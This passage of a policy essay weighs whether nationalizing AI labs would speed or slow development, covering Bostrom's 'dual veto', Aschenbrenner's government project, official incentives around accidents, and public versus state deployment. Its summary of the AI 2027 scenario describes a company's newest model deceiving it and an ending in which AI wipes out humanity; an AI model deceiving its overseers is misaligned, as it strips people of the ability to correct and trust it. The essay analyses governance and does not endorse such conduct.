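Thierer's strongest point about safety is that when several developers offer models, people who distrust one can use another. If everyone relied on a single state model, a hidden flaw would affect everyone at once, and they would have no independent model to compare with the state's.

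### Two vetoes or one

Bostrom would keep the developers in private hands. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments around the world can buy shares in them. The host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Bostrom wrote in June 2025 that the industry already roughly resembled this model, and Anthropic's stock market listing has since brought it closer.

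He argues that this arrangement would create "a kind of dual veto". The company could refuse to build or sell something, and the government could block a product the company wanted to sell. In a government project, only the government would have to agree.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company and a government can each veto a release, and that each independently blocks 60% of dangerous releases and mistakenly blocks 20% of safe ones. Together they would block 84% of dangerous releases and 36% of safe ones. A second veto therefore slows down useful models as well as dangerous ones. It adds much less protection if both sides rely on the same tests or are equally afraid of China, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

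Both kinds of veto occurred in 2026, with the suspension of Fable 5 and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. The refusal had limited effect because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI.

Bostrom recognizes this weakness. If one company gives up a profitable product because it seems harmful, another may sell it instead, which he counts as an argument for having one leading company or very few. A company's veto would therefore be strongest if the labs merged but stayed private. The merged company would have no American rivals, but it would still have investors, customers and exposure to lawsuits. It would also still need revenue, so it might release a model too early unless the government stopped it.

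The two vetoes might not stay independent for long. Bostrom expects fast progress in AI to outpace ordinary regulation, so effective oversight might require government representatives inside the company or even a formal partnership. Officials and managers would be less likely to block each other's decisions as they worked more closely together.

Bostrom also suggests a technical safeguard under which data centers would run only while enough countries kept sending them coded messages. He proposes this to discourage the host government from seizing a company or its foreign investors' shares, but if enough other countries considered a project reckless, they could also stop it by withholding their messages.

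### What the detailed scenarios assume

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. As *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* describes it, Washington would bring the labs and the leading cloud providers into a voluntary consortium for national security. This would end most of the competition between American labs and make ordinary customers less important, leaving the race with China as the main pressure on the project.

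Aschenbrenner expects the project to build computing capacity very quickly. He also hopes that a secure lead over China would let the United States use part of that lead, perhaps six months, to make its systems safe. His case for a fast project is better supported than his hope for a pause. He argues at length that private companies can't protect such a powerful technology from spies and shouldn't be in charge of it, but he gives less reason to think that officials who saw the race as vital to national survival would give up six months of their lead.

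*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. China merges its own AI developers, but the American president decides against nationalizing OpenBrain. The company keeps its best models for its own research to stay ahead of China. It releases a cheaper model to the public because other American companies have launched competing products.

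Later, evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest model is deceiving the company. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it, with China only about two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, the committee keeps using the model and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, and the government forces other American developers to give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain so that it can keep its lead while working on safety.

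In both endings of *AI 2027*, the same committee faces the same rival, so the scenario doesn't argue that government involvement makes development faster or slower. It does argue that merging can offset a delay by taking computing power from domestic rivals. Even then, OpenBrain remains a company with products to sell, so the scenario offers little evidence about how a lab would behave without revenue.

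### Would officials pay for an accident?

People who expect a public lab to be careful usually assume that it would count harm to the public as its own loss. That assumption changes the decision in the invented example. When a month's lead is worth $1 billion, officials wait only if they count a serious incident as a loss of more than $200 billion, which is 40% of the $500 billion of harm to society. The program's own loss is only 2% of that $500 billion.

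Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to make officials care about the rest. But voters and legislators can punish only the failures they know about. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman didn't learn of it until he became president. If a secret AI program expected to conceal half its incidents, its expected loss from each would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, and a month of testing would be worth only $25 million to it.

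A public accident can halt an agency's program for years. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew, NASA didn't launch another shuttle for 32 months, far longer than any AI company's pause in 2026. But neither the risk of a long shutdown nor the absence of a profit motive had made NASA delay the flight. It was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and it went ahead after engineers at a contractor had warned against launching in the cold.

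Congress could make officials bear more of the consequences of accidents, for example by requiring the lab to compensate victims from its own budget or to report accidents publicly. Such measures would give officials some of the reasons for caution that a private company has, but secrecy would make them hard to apply to military work.

### Public sale or use by the state

Much of the disagreement about speed comes from using "deployment" to mean both public release and use within government. A government can keep a model from the public for years while its own agencies use it every day.

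| | No close foreign rival | Close foreign rival |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the state | Little cost to waiting, though agencies may want the model for routine work | Strong pressure to use the model early |
| Sale to the public | No profit to lose, so officials can wait a long time | Further reason to wait, because rivals could learn from a released model |

Nationalization would probably slow public sales. Forethought argues that competition gives companies a strong reason to sell better products sooner, to more people and for less money, and that a single project wouldn't naturally have this reason. Bostrom adds that a government might restrict sales of the most capable systems even to its own citizens, because the same systems could have military uses. (He expects that it might do this to private companies too, so public ownership isn't the only route to less access.)

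A close foreign rival could lead a government to release its models rather than keep them to itself. If US officials feared that other countries would come to depend on Chinese models, they might release American ones quickly and sell them cheaply abroad. A company half owned by the state would also still need revenue. Public sales are most likely to slow if the government runs the lab as an agency, doesn't depend on sales and cares more about secrecy than about foreign customers.

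The effect on use by the state is harder to predict, because it depends on how close the rival is and how accountable officials would be for an accident. If the rival were close and officials faced little accountability, nationalization would probably speed up state use. The military would no longer have to persuade a private supplier to accept its terms, and few outsiders could see what it was doing. A slower public release would not make up for this if the main danger came from a powerful model inside government networks.

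Forethought suggests a design that would keep some commercial pressure. A central project would only train models and test their safety. It would share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. The project would earn nothing by rushing its tests, but the companies would keep pressing it for newer models, and the government could stop sharing them at any time. Forethought considers such market mechanisms less reliable than having several independent projects, because a company has to sell good products to survive, while a government would keep the arrangement only as a matter of policy.
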